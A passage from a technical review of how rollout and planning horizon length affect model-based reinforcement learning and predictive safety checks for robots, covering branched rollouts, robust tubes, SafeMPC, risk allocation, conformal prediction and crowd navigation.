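The term with $\gamma^k$ accounts for starting from states that an older policy reached. It shrinks as the current policy takes more steps. The term with k accounts for model error, and it grows linearly here because the bound measures that error in probabilities.

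Adding one step to the rollout lowers the first error term by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ and raises the other by $\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi$. Since $\gamma^k$ is never more than 1, the increase is always at least twice the decrease. Taken literally, the guarantee is best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

The bound is this pessimistic because it assumes that the model's predictions are worthless wherever the current policy acts differently from the one that produced the training data. Janner and colleagues tested this assumption by training a model on one policy's data and measuring its error as the policy changed. The error rose, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

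They therefore replaced $\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi$ with $\varepsilon_{m'}$, the model's error under the current policy. With this change, adding one step to a rollout of length k improves the guarantee as long as $\varepsilon_{m'}<\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$. With γ = 0.99 and $\varepsilon_\pi$ = 0.1, the best k is 0 if the model error is 0.1, 11 if it is 0.09, and 69 if it is 0.05. The formula explains why an intermediate length can be best, but it is too sensitive to model error to be used for choosing one.

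Janner and colleagues compared rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The best schedule raised k steadily from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping k at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. They judged the model accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, yet policies trained on those rollouts did worse than policies trained on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

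One-step rollouts can work in training because the algorithm also learns a value function, an estimate of the long-run reward from each state. Repeated updates to that estimate let the policy account for distant consequences, even though no single rollout includes them. A collision-only safety check has no such estimate, so the Hopper result doesn't support using a short safety horizon. The failure at 500 steps is more relevant, because a check that relied on such a model would use the same inaccurate predictions.

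Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization*, extended branched rollouts to tasks that change without notice. In one of their six simulated environments, a four-legged robot can have a crippled leg, and the model and policy have to infer the change from recent observations. Their version of the guarantee covers rollouts of at least one step, and it tends to get worse as the rollout length k increases, whatever the size of the errors. One-step rollouts were also mostly the best in the experiments, and longer ones tended to lower the return. Running the whole task inside the model was much worse than branching with k = 1.

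A model-free method eventually overtook Hiraoka and colleagues' method in three of the environments, even though theirs used short rollouts. They suspected that the model's errors were the cause, and a version that gradually replaced model-generated data with real data matched or beat the model-free method. A safety check can't make that switch, because it always has to predict what hasn't happened yet.

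### Two reasons for an intermediate length

The best rollout length also depends on what the rollout is for. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses two kinds of rollout in one algorithm. A distribution rollout of 20 steps starts from stored states and reaches states the current policy would visit. From there, a training rollout of 5 steps estimates how a small change in the policy would change the return.

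If the distribution rollout is too short, the policy learns from states that older policies reached, and if it is too long, model errors distort the states. A short training rollout relies heavily on the learned value function, which may be wrong. A long one makes the estimated gradient (the direction in which to adjust the policy) unreliable, because computing it means multiplying together the effect of each step on the next, and that product can grow extremely large even when the model is exact.

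Kubo and colleagues tested both lengths on ten simulated tasks, with eight training runs for each setting. Using both rollouts worked better than removing either one. They then varied the distribution rollout (0, 10, 20 and 40 steps) and, separately, the training rollout (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps). A fairly long distribution rollout, such as 20 steps, worked better than none, and 5 steps was a good compromise for the training rollout.

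Kubo and colleagues' results also show that the effect of rollout length depends on other settings. Without the training rollout, their algorithm corresponds to Janner and colleagues' method, and it did notably worse on every task. But Kubo and colleagues ran this version with one policy update per real step, whereas Janner and colleagues used 20 to 40. More updates improved its results but lengthened computing time.

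The values 20 and 5 are little help in choosing N, because a safety check starts from the present state, so it has no outdated starting states to correct, and it needs gradients only if its search uses them. A designer can still ask what each extra step is for. In a stop-required check, one number sets both how far ahead the check looks for a collision and how long the backup plan has to reach the terminal safe set, but a designer could choose these two lengths separately.

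### Why a less accurate model calls for a shorter horizon

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives a theoretical reason to plan over a shorter horizon than that of the system's real goal. The discount γ sets the horizon. A reward k steps away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, so lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10. The real goal has a discount of $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner may use a smaller one. The planning loss is the return the system loses by following the plan that is best in its estimated model at the planner's discount, instead of the truly best plan.

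Part of this loss comes from neglecting the distant future. It is at most

$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step. If the true discount is 0.99 and the planner uses 0.9, this comes to 90 times the largest reward, out of a possible total of 100. The rest of the loss comes from errors in the estimated model. Its bound rises with the planner's horizon and falls as the model gets more data. If the model is exact, only the neglect of the future remains, and a shorter horizon can only make the plan worse. With an estimated model, as Jiang and colleagues stress, the policy found with a shorter horizon can be better.

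Model errors do more damage at long horizons partly because of overfitting. With γ = 0, the planner takes the largest immediate reward, so if the rewards are known, its choice does not depend on the predicted next states. As γ rises, more policies are optimal under some possible model, so the planner has more ways to pick one that looks good only because of noise in the data.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested how quickly the set of possibly optimal policies grows with γ. It found that the growth appears to be gradual, which makes lowering γ an effective way to limit overfitting. It also replicated Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Intermediate values of γ did best, and the best value rose as the model learned from more trajectories. *POMRL* (2022) also reports that the best horizon gets longer with more samples of each action in each state.

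The right horizon depends on more than the amount of data. According to *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024), model errors matter less where actions have little effect on what happens next, because choosing a poor policy then changes little. The paper's bound depends on properties of the true system that the planner doesn't know, so it can inform a rule of thumb but can't be used to calculate the right horizon.

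A stop-required check has a similar selection problem because it accepts an action if any backup plan passes. Suppose an action is fatal, so every backup plan would fail, but model error gives each plan an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 10% with 10 plans and 63% with 100. These numbers exaggerate the effect because real plans share many of the same errors, but a longer horizon still gives the check more plans and so more chances to miss a danger.

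The comparison is limited because a discount gradually reduces the weight of future rewards. With γ = 0.9, an error in a reward predicted 20 steps ahead has only 12% of its full weight. A safety check usually gives a predicted violation at step 20 the same weight as one at step 1, so errors late in the rollout can determine its result.

### Changing the horizon of a finished planner

The experiment closest to lengthening the horizon of an existing safety check is in *HaM-World* (2026), which introduces a world model for simulated robots. At every real step, its planner draws 128 candidate sequences of N actions and uses the model to predict the outcome of each. It scores each sequence by the predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of the value of the last state. The planner then draws new candidates close to the 16 best, and after six such rounds it executes the first action.

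The default horizon, N, is 6 steps. After training, the researchers froze the model's weights and changed only N. The four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart (Cartpole), making a two-legged robot run (Cheetah), moving an arm to a target (Reacher), and spinning an object with a finger (Finger).

| Task | Return at N = 6 | Best return | Return at N = 20 | Change from 6 to 20 | Computing time at N = 20 |
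|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (N = 12) | 61.7 | +4.8% | 4.6 times |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (N = 14) | 168.1 | −8.8% | 3.3 times |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (N = 6) | 126.0 | −16.3% | 3.3 times |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (N = 6) | 36.0 | −85.8% | 3.2 times |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. The gains at 12 and 14 steps may be partly due to chance, because they are only slightly larger than the spread between the three training runs (3.8 on Cartpole and 8.4 on Cheetah). The drop on Finger is far too large to be due to chance.

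The planner replanned after every action, but these losses still occurred because each new decision depended on a fresh 20-step prediction. This is good evidence that looking further ahead with the same model can produce worse decisions. We can't tell from it whether a safety check would have missed more dangers or raised more false alarms, because either could accompany a low return.

*HaM-World* explains the pattern as a trade-off between foresight and accuracy, and its prediction errors grew steeply. On Finger, the error rose from 0.72 at 3 steps to 11.55 at 20. On Reacher, it rose from 1.28 to 14.05, yet Reacher lost far less of its return. Each model's error is expressed in its own internal coordinates, so comparisons between tasks are rough, but error size alone doesn't seem to explain the collapse on Finger.

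The researchers also tested how prediction errors affect the choice of action. They gave HaM-World 64 candidate action sequences in each of 600 situations, then ran the same sequences in the simulator to find out which was best. HaM-World picked the best candidate in 33% of situations, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2, a widely used planning method. When the systems acted on their choices, HaM-World also earned a higher return, 123 against 97.

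A planner can tolerate errors like these because it only needs to rank the candidates correctly. A safety check compares each prediction with a fixed constraint, so a uniform error across candidates can reverse all its verdicts. For example, if a model predicts 1 m too much clearance for every plan, the planner can still find the plan with the most clearance, but the check may pass that plan even though it ends in a collision. A model's success in planning at some horizon is therefore weak evidence that a safety check can use it at that horizon.

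### Training separately for each horizon

Longer horizons did less harm in *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), which trains planners to cope with visual changes such as new backgrounds and lighting. The paper compared horizons of 3, 5 and 10 steps on the same finger-spinning task, here with camera images as input, and on a task where a robot arm opens a door. The longer horizons slowed learning, but all three reached similar final returns.

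Park and colleagues trained a separate system for each horizon and unrolled the model over that horizon during training, so the system that planned 10 steps ahead had been trained to predict 10 steps ahead. HaM-World's model learned from sequences of 8 steps, and its planner used a 6-step horizon while collecting the training data. A 20-step plan therefore required predictions well beyond the length the model was trained on.

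The two results are compatible, since Park and colleagues stopped at 10 steps and HaM-World's worst results were at 20. HaM-World's sweep is also closer to raising N in a system already in use, while Park and colleagues' experiment is closer to designing a new system around a longer horizon.

Park and colleagues credit their training method with preventing the accumulated errors from harming the final policy. The experiment can't establish this because they didn't run the same planner without the method at each horizon. They attribute the slower learning to compounding prediction errors, which is also plausible, but another possible reason is that longer plans are harder to search for. Slow learning could itself be a hazard for a safety check that keeps learning while in use, and final return doesn't measure how many accidents happened during learning.

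### Scoring a step that the system never reaches

A long horizon can also look bad because of how the planner scores its plans. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML workshop, 2026) studies planners that optimise N steps, execute only the first K, and then replan. Some of these planners score a plan only by how close its last predicted state is to the goal, even though the system always replans before carrying out the plan that far.

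Planning further ahead can make a robot perform worse even with a perfect model. Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal, plans 20 steps ahead, and executes 5 steps before replanning. A plan that goes straight to the goal and stays there gets a perfect score, but so does one that waits for 15 steps and then goes. If the planner picks the second plan, the robot waits for 5 steps and replans from the same place, so it may wait forever. With a horizon of 5 steps, only the direct plan gets a perfect score. Someone comparing the two horizons might blame the model's long-range predictions when the fault is in the scoring rule.

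Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state at the end of the executed steps repaired performance on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, and on TwoRoom, a navigation task. Adding up a cost over all the steps substantially repaired performance on their wider set of standard tasks. They conclude that a planner can fail even when its underlying model is usable.

Better scoring was not enough for navigation tasks in which heading towards the goal is misleading. On one such task, the best single-score planner succeeded 26.5% of the time, while a system that chose intermediate waypoints and used a local controller to reach them succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. Vesessook and Yang note that retrieving the most similar recorded example was also highly competitive, so the gain may not depend on sophisticated planning.

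The predictive safety filter from the first section avoids the waiting problem because it tests the constraints at every step and doesn't score progress. The system may never reach the last state of its backup plan either, but that is harmless because the plan only has to show that an escape exists. Checking only the last predicted state would be unsound, since a plan could pass through an obstacle and still end somewhere safe.

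### What an intermediate optimum supports

HaM-World's sweep and the theory of Jiang and colleagues both count against the rule that a planner with a learned model should always use the longest horizon its compute allows. The experiments don't support a particular number for N. The length of a planning step in HaM-World also varies by task. Each step repeats the same action for two simulator steps on Finger and four on the other tasks, so a 20-step plan spans 40 simulator steps on Finger and 80 on the others.

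The results also leave the cause uncertain. HaM-World's planner drew the same number of candidates per round at every horizon, although longer plans are harder to search. A Cheetah action has six numbers, so the plan grows from 36 numbers at N = 6 to 120 at N = 20. On Cartpole, the only task that still gained at 20 steps, it grows from 6 to 20. This fits the idea that drawing too few candidates caused some of the losses. But a Finger plan has only 40 numbers at N = 20, and Finger lost far more than Cheetah, so the number of candidates can't be the whole explanation.

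Comparisons between horizons also depend on whether the system is retrained for each one. A model trained only on short predictions may do badly at 20 steps for reasons that more suitable training would remove. Training a new system for each horizon removes that disadvantage, but it also changes the data each system collects, so the horizon is no longer the only difference between them.

The scoring rule probably also affects which rollout length works best. HaM-World's planner adds up the rewards at each step, so it avoids the fault in planners that score only the last state. But it also adds a learned value for everything after step N, which makes short horizons look better than they would in a check without that estimate. The nearest equivalent in a safety check is the terminal safe set, which a collision-only check lacks.

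Repeating the sweep with the simulator in place of the learned model could separate these causes, but *HaM-World* doesn't report this comparison. If return still fell at 20 steps, prediction error could not be the cause, and the search or the value estimate would be more likely. If the fall disappeared, the learned model would be the cause. To answer the question for safety checks, the experiment would also have to include constraints and count missed dangers and false alarms separately at each horizon.

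## How allowances for uncertainty can leave no permitted action

A designer can make a safety check allow for prediction errors, usually by adding a margin wide enough to cover them. Because prediction error tends to grow with each step, the margin has to grow too. At a long enough horizon, it can use up all the available room, so that the check blocks every action, including harmless ones.

### Checking every state the system might be in

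A robust check predicts a set of states, called the reachable set, instead of a single state. It starts from the measured state and works out, step by step, every state the system could be in, given the planned actions and the largest disturbances the designer allows for. An action passes only if some plan keeps the whole set within the constraints at every step.

If the set is an interval or a ball, the check can treat it as a central prediction with a radius around it. The whole set meets the constraints when the centre stays at least one radius away from every limit. This method, called constraint tightening, tests a single trajectory against stricter limits.

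A small example shows how this can fail. Let x be how far a balancing machine leans, and let

$$x' = 1.2x + u + w, \qquad |x|\le 1,\quad |u|\le 0.3,\quad |w|\le 0.1.$$

Left alone, the lean x grows by 20% per step. The controller chooses the correction u, and w is an unpredictable push. Even at x = 1, full correction and the worst push give 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1, so a controller that observes x at every step can keep the machine within its limits forever.

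Now suppose that the check looks for a list of N actions fixed in advance. Nothing corrects an early push, so its effect grows by 20% per step while new pushes add to it. After k steps the radius of the reachable set is

$$0.1\,(1+1.2+\dots+1.2^{k-1}) = 0.5\,(1.2^k-1).$$

This is the sum for compounding error from earlier, with ε = 0.1 and L = 1.2. The radius is 0.993 after six steps and 1.29 after seven. The limits are 1 on either side of zero, so the seven-step set can't fit within them, wherever it is centred, and every seven-step plan is infeasible even for a machine standing perfectly upright.

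With N = 6, this check makes no errors. It allows an action exactly when the next state will be within the limits regardless of the push, because full correction from that state just satisfies the tightened constraints. In this example, increasing N to 7 makes the check block every action, with no gradual rise in false alarms to warn the designer.

A stop-required check can fail at a shorter horizon, because the last reachable set has to fit inside the terminal safe set, which is usually smaller than the set the constraints allow. If the terminal safe set runs from −0.5 to 0.5, no plan passes at N = 4, because the last reachable set has a radius of 0.54.

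### Planning to react

The seven-step check fails because it assumes that the controller will carry out all seven actions without observing the machine, when in fact it observes the machine after every action. A better calculation includes a rule for adjusting the planned action, such as subtracting 0.7 times the difference between the real state and the predicted one. Only half of any difference then remains after each step (1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5), and the radius stays below 0.2 at every horizon. In the simplest case, u = −0.7x, the prediction is centred on zero.

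| Steps ahead | Radius with fixed actions | Radius with reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.364 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.197 |
| 7 | 1.292 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 0.200 |

Engineers call such a sequence of sets a tube. Keeping the tube narrow takes control effort. Correcting a difference of 0.2 uses 0.14 of the available 0.3, which leaves 0.16 for the plan. That is enough here, and the check is perfect at every horizon.

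With a weaker motor, a poor choice of feedback can also rule out every plan. If |u| can be at most 0.13, a controller can still hold the machine within 0.15 of upright forever. But the corrections reserved by the 0.7 rule reach 0.131 by the fifth action, so every five-step plan is infeasible. A stronger reaction, 1.2 times the difference, cancels each push at the next step. It needs a reserve of only 0.12, and feasible plans exist at every horizon.

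Of the seven-step margin of 1.29, 0.1 is unavoidable for any controller, because the last push comes after the last action. The other 1.19, over 90% of the margin, comes from the calculation ignoring the controller's reactions. If the controller could not observe the machine for seven steps, perhaps because a radio link had failed, the fixed-action calculation would be right and the block would be justified.

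Farokhi and colleagues face the same problem in their learned filter. Their margin has one part for model error, which shrinks towards zero if the data are varied enough, and another for random noise, which remains. In a version that plans several steps ahead, they tighten only the constraint on the next state. They explain that tightening the later ones would be more conservative because the calculation leaves out future measurements. To guarantee that the optimization stays feasible, they would have to search over feedback rules instead of fixed inputs, which takes more computation.

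That search is difficult because each reaction changes the differences that later reactions respond to. *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a method called system level synthesis. The optimiser chooses how strongly each future state and input will respond to each disturbance. For a linear system, these responses obey linear equations, and the feedback rule can be calculated from them. The optimiser can then fit the feedback to each situation. Li and colleagues judge how conservative a filter is mainly by the size of the set of states in which it can keep the system safe.

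### SafeMPC and the pendulum

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues tested how the horizon affects a robust check whose model is still being learned. Their method, SafeMPC, lets a system explore only where it has a plan for returning to a terminal safe set.

SafeMPC starts with a rough physical model and learns the remaining error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. If the unknown part of the dynamics is smooth enough, then with a chosen probability the true error lies within β standard deviations of the estimate everywhere at once. The chance that this bound fails therefore applies once to the whole model and doesn't add up over the steps of a plan. The β that the theory requires can be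 very cautious, so Koller and colleagues used β = 2 in their experiments, which their proof therefore doesn't strictly cover.

The reachable sets are ellipsoids. At each step, SafeMPC moves and stretches the current ellipsoid using a linear approximation of the model. It then enlarges the result to cover the Gaussian process's uncertainty and the error of the linear approximation. Part of that error grows with the square of the ellipsoid's size, so a large ellipsoid grows disproportionately fast. Fitting everything into an ellipsoid enlarges the set further, since even the smallest ellipse around a rectangle has 57% more area than the rectangle. With fixed inputs, the sets "can quickly grow unreasonably large", so SafeMPC plans with feedback that pulls the real state back towards the centre.

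The experiment used a simulated pendulum, 0.5 m long, balanced upright by a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The terminal safe set was a region around upright where a simple controller could hold the pendulum. The physical model underestimated the mass and ignored friction, and the Gaussian process started with 25 measurements from inside the safe set. In the main test, the researchers could place the pendulum in any state. SafeMPC repeatedly chose the state and action whose outcome was most uncertain, among those for which an N-step plan would bring the whole ellipsoid back into the terminal safe set. The researchers compared horizons from 1 to 5 by how much information the measurements gave about the unknown dynamics.

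With N = 1, SafeMPC could go only one step outside the safe set, and it soon had little left to learn. N = 4 gave the best result. With N = 5, SafeMPC was too cautious at first because the uncertainty about the final state was too large. Shorter horizons gathered more information early on, but longer ones overtook them as data accumulated and the ellipsoids shrank. In another test, where the pendulum had to continue from wherever it was, N = 4 was again best and N = 5 was slightly behind after 200 steps.

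In an extended version of the work, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues found that horizons of 3 and 4 performed similarly after 50 steps of the continuing test, but the horizon of 4 had improved far more after 200 steps. They fixed the feedback gains in advance because choosing them during planning seemed too difficult numerically. Better feedback might therefore have moved the best horizon beyond 4.

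These pendulum results measure learning, not dangers the check missed. As with the planners in the previous section, the best horizon grew longer as the model learned. An overcautious check also slows its own improvement, because the system can collect data only where the check allows it to go.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, describe the same pattern for a drone that learns its dynamics in flight. At first the reachable sets are large and the plans cautious. As data comes in, the sets shrink and the plans become less cautious. Every plan must be safe under all the models that still fit the data and must end in a known safe set. The implementation approximates the reachable set with a finite number of sampled models instead of ellipsoids. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, learning ends after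 a limited number of updates with nearly optimal performance, though noise limits how close to optimal it can get.

### Dividing the risk among the steps

A robust check must allow for the worst combination of disturbances, however unlikely. If each push on the balancing machine were +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, 20 pushes in the same direction would occur about once in 500,000 attempts. A probabilistic check instead accepts a small risk, such as a 5% chance that the plan violates a constraint at any point within the horizon.

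If each of 20 independent steps has a 5% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 64%. The simplest way to keep the total risk within 5% is to use Boole's inequality, by which the chance of at least one event is at most the sum of the separate chances. If each of N steps has a risk of 5%/N, the total cannot exceed 5%, whether or not the steps are independent. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divides the risk this way to plan around moving agents.

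With Gaussian errors and a one-sided constraint, a 5% risk requires a margin of 1.64 standard deviations. Dividing that risk equally among the N steps raises the margin to 2.81 standard deviations at N = 20 and 3.29 at N = 100. The rise is slow because a Gaussian distribution has thin tails. The standard deviation can grow much faster, depending on how much of each error carries over to the next step. The table gives the margin at the last step, in units of the one-step standard deviation.

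| Horizon N | Standard deviations required | Half of each error survives | All of it survives | Errors grow by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 3.24 | 12.6 | 162 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 3.80 | 32.9 | about 400 million |

Dividing the risk accounts for only a factor of 1.7 in the increase from N = 1 to N = 20. In the last column, growth in the prediction error accounts for the remaining factor of 58. A designer whose Gaussian check blocks every action at long horizons should therefore look first at the feedback and the model.

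Dividing the permitted risk among steps widens the margin more when the designer can't assume the noise has thin tails. Farokhi and colleagues use a bound in which the noise margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, where δ is the permitted risk. They apply it to a single step. Dividing δ over 100 steps would make that part of the margin ten times as wide, even if the noise stayed the same.

In their extended SafeMPC study, Koller and colleagues tested safety at different horizons by comparing SafeMPC with a controller that limits the probability of violations along its plan but has no return plan or fallback. The task was to move a cart along a rail while balancing a pole, without reaching the end of the rail or letting the pole fall. In 48 attempts at each horizon, the controller without a fallback failed 87.5% of the time at N = 5, 10.4% at N = 10 and 18.7% at N = 15.

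Koller and colleagues attribute the failures at N = 5 to the controller ignoring later consequences. At N = 15, they suspect the controller often could not find a feasible plan and then had no safe action available. The percentages correspond to 42, 5 and 9 failures, so the improvement from 5 steps to 10 is clear, but the rise at 15 could be due to chance. SafeMPC, which added a two-step return plan, had no failures at any of the three horizons, but it made little progress towards the target with the shortest.

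### Less wasteful margins

The risk doesn't have to be the same at every step. Suppose a 20-step plan passes close to an obstacle only once. The designer can keep the total risk to at most 5% by allowing 4% at that step and dividing the remaining 1% among the other 19. The margin near the obstacle then falls from 2.81 standard deviations to 1.75. Elsewhere it rises to 3.28, which does no harm if there is plenty of room.

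Boole's inequality also overstates the chance of an error when errors persist. If a pedestrian turns left unexpectedly, the prediction is likely to be wrong at both step 10 and step 11. The inequality adds the probabilities of these two errors, even though the same turn caused both.

Conformal prediction can avoid this double counting. It sets a margin from measured errors without assuming they follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. The designer takes recorded trajectories that the predictor has not trained on, measures the error on each and sorts the errors. With 99 recordings, a margin equal to the 95th smallest error has at least a 95% chance of covering the error on a new trajectory, provided that trajectory comes from the same source as the recordings.

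Dividing the risk among the steps requires many more recordings. A 5% risk needs at least 19 recordings. Dividing it over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, which needs at least 399, and dividing it over 100 steps needs at least 1,999. With fewer recordings, the margin is infinite, so no plan can pass.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the division by giving each trajectory a single score. They multiply the error at each step by a weight and take the largest result:

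$$R=\max(\alpha_1R_1,\dots,\alpha_NR_N).$$

Here $R_k$ is the error at step k and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. If C is the 95% threshold for R, then with at least 95% probability the error stays below $C/\alpha_k$ at every step. Without weights, the large errors at the last steps would set the threshold, and the margin would be as wide at step 1 as at step N. An optimiser uses some of the recordings to choose the weights that make the threshold smallest. The researchers set the final threshold on separate recordings, because reusing the first set would invalidate the guarantee.

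Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on simulated pedestrians, predicting 20 positions over the next 2.5 seconds. The target was to cover 95% of whole trajectories. Over 100 trials, the regions made by dividing the risk covered 99.45% on average, while those made with the single score covered 95.58% and were much smaller. For the altitude of a simulated fighter jet over 25 steps, the figures were 99.3% and 95.3%, but the single score shrank the regions less. They think it helped more with the pedestrians because very large errors were more common there.

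The number of recordings supports that explanation. With about 600 recorded pedestrian trajectories, a risk of 0.25% means that the margin at each step has to cover the largest error in the whole set, so one unusual pedestrian can determine it. If the errors at different steps had been independent, these margins would have covered only about 97% of trajectories. The measured coverage was 99.45%, which suggests that the errors persisted from step to step.

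Cleaveland and colleagues measure the regions' coverage and size in their experiments, and leave planning with the regions to future work. The guarantee might no longer hold if people walk differently around a robot than they did in the recordings.

### How false alarms accumulate

Some checks examine each predicted state separately and reject a plan if any of them triggers an alarm. A classifier might, for example, label each predicted image safe or unsafe. Even if its false-alarm rate is the same at every step, a longer plan gives it more opportunities for a mistake. With a 1% rate and independent errors, the chance of rejecting a safe plan is

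$$1-0.99^N,$$

which is 9.6% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100. If the same mistake affects every step, the chance stays at 1%. Real checks usually fall somewhere in between, since neighbouring predictions look alike.

To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% over 100 independent steps, the classifier could raise a false alarm on only one in 10,000 images. A designer can often reach that rate by making the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more dangers. The designer could also require alarms at several consecutive steps, though this can miss a brief hazard.

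Considering more plans also reduces false alarms. If each of ten safe plans has an independent 63% chance of rejection, the check has only a 1% chance of rejecting all ten. But considering ten plans also means the check has ten chances to pass a fatal action by mistake.

### The freezing robot problem

Growing uncertainty can make a robot in a crowd stop altogether. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, even though a usable path typically exists.

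A longer horizon can stop a robust check from finding a way past a person. In one example, a person is walking towards a robot along the middle of a corridor 3 m wide. Both are 0.6 m wide, and the robot's model allows for the person drifting sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. After one second, the person could be anywhere in a band 1.6 m wide, which leaves the robot 0.7 m on either side. After two seconds, the band is 2.6 m wide and leaves only 0.2 m on either side. If the two will meet in two seconds, a check with a one-second horizon lets the robot continue, while a two-second check finds no way past, even though the person will actually leave room on at least one side.

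Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this growth an uncertainty explosion. Earlier researchers had tried to control it with more accurate models of individual people. Others held the predicted uncertainty at the level of the sensor's measurement error, reasoning that the robot would soon observe and replan. Like the feedback rule for the balancing machine, this accounts for future observations. It works when the crowd is sparse, but Trautman argues that uncertainty isn't the main cause of freezing.

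Even if a robot knows exactly where each person will walk, several people approaching shoulder to shoulder leave no gap between their predicted paths. The robot has to go around them, even if they would let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. A perfect forecast of each person's path would not have helped, because the forecast left out how people respond to the robot.

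Trautman's solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The model, called interacting Gaussian processes, gives a low probability to combinations in which the paths come too close to each other. A path through the crowd can then be likely because the people on either side are also likely to move a little. The robot's next movement comes from this joint prediction. An extended version allows for several possible destinations for each person.

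Trautman compared the approach with other navigation methods in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the extended version performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version. A common reactive method, which chooses movements from the immediate surroundings, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Expecting cooperation made the robot more likely to move in these crowds and also safer, partly because wide evasive manoeuvres are themselves dangerous.

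The results agree with Fraichard's suspicion that museum visitors had been avoiding the tour-guide robots. But they come from one dining hall and don't guarantee that a particular person will move. A check that relies on cooperation can miss a danger if someone is looking at a phone or cannot step aside.

Another option is to keep the robot away from places where it might freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths and uses them to mark a zone where the robot could freeze or get in people's way. The robot then changes its velocity early enough to avoid the zone, limiting how sharply it turns so that its sensors don't lose track of the obstacles. In difficult scenarios, this reduced freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. A longer prediction helps here because the robot uses it to change course while it still has room.

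## How the search for a safe plan fails at long horizons

Some safety checks allow an action if they find one backup plan that the model predicts is safe. These checks tend to miss dangers, because they admit a fatal action if the model wrongly predicts that even one plan is safe. Other checks, such as those that use worst-case sets, require a plan to be safe in every modelled future. They tend to raise false alarms, because wrongly predicting harm in a single future is enough to block a harmless action.

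### How a search picks out model errors

If an action is fatal, every backup plan that could follow it is unsafe. The table gives the chance that at least one of these plans still passes the safety check, assuming the model's errors on different plans are independent.

| Chance that each unsafe plan passes | 10 plans | 100 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
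| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

False alarms accumulate in the same way when every modelled future has to be safe.

A longer horizon can raise both the number of plans and the error rate. With two possible actions per step, there are 1,024 plans of 10 steps and more than a million of 20 steps. Because prediction errors usually grow with each step, the model is more likely to be wrong about where a long plan ends.

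This makes only the stop-required check more likely to miss a danger. If a collision-only check uses an exact search, extra steps still can't change its result from a block to a pass.

Real plans share many of their errors, which makes it less likely that at least one unsafe plan passes the check. Suppose all 100 plans end 1 m inside an obstacle, and the model's error in predicted clearance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Each plan then has a 2.3% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 90% if the errors are independent, 38% if half of the variance is common to all the plans, and 2.3% if the whole error is common. When the model overestimates the brakes, the error is almost entirely common, so trying more plans adds little risk. But if that error is large enough, all the plans pass together, and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

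The calculation treats the plans as random draws, so it understates the risk from an optimiser. An optimiser keeps changing its plan in ways the model predicts will improve it, so it can end up where the model is most wrong. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that this can lead a planner to inputs for which a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. The problem is worse for a model trained only on recorded data, because no new experience corrects it.

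### Games in which deeper search picks worse moves

A related problem arose in game-playing programs. Chess programs traditionally use minimax search, which looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a rough evaluation, and works backwards assuming that each player picks their best move. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl analysed artificial games in which deeper minimax search chose worse moves, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

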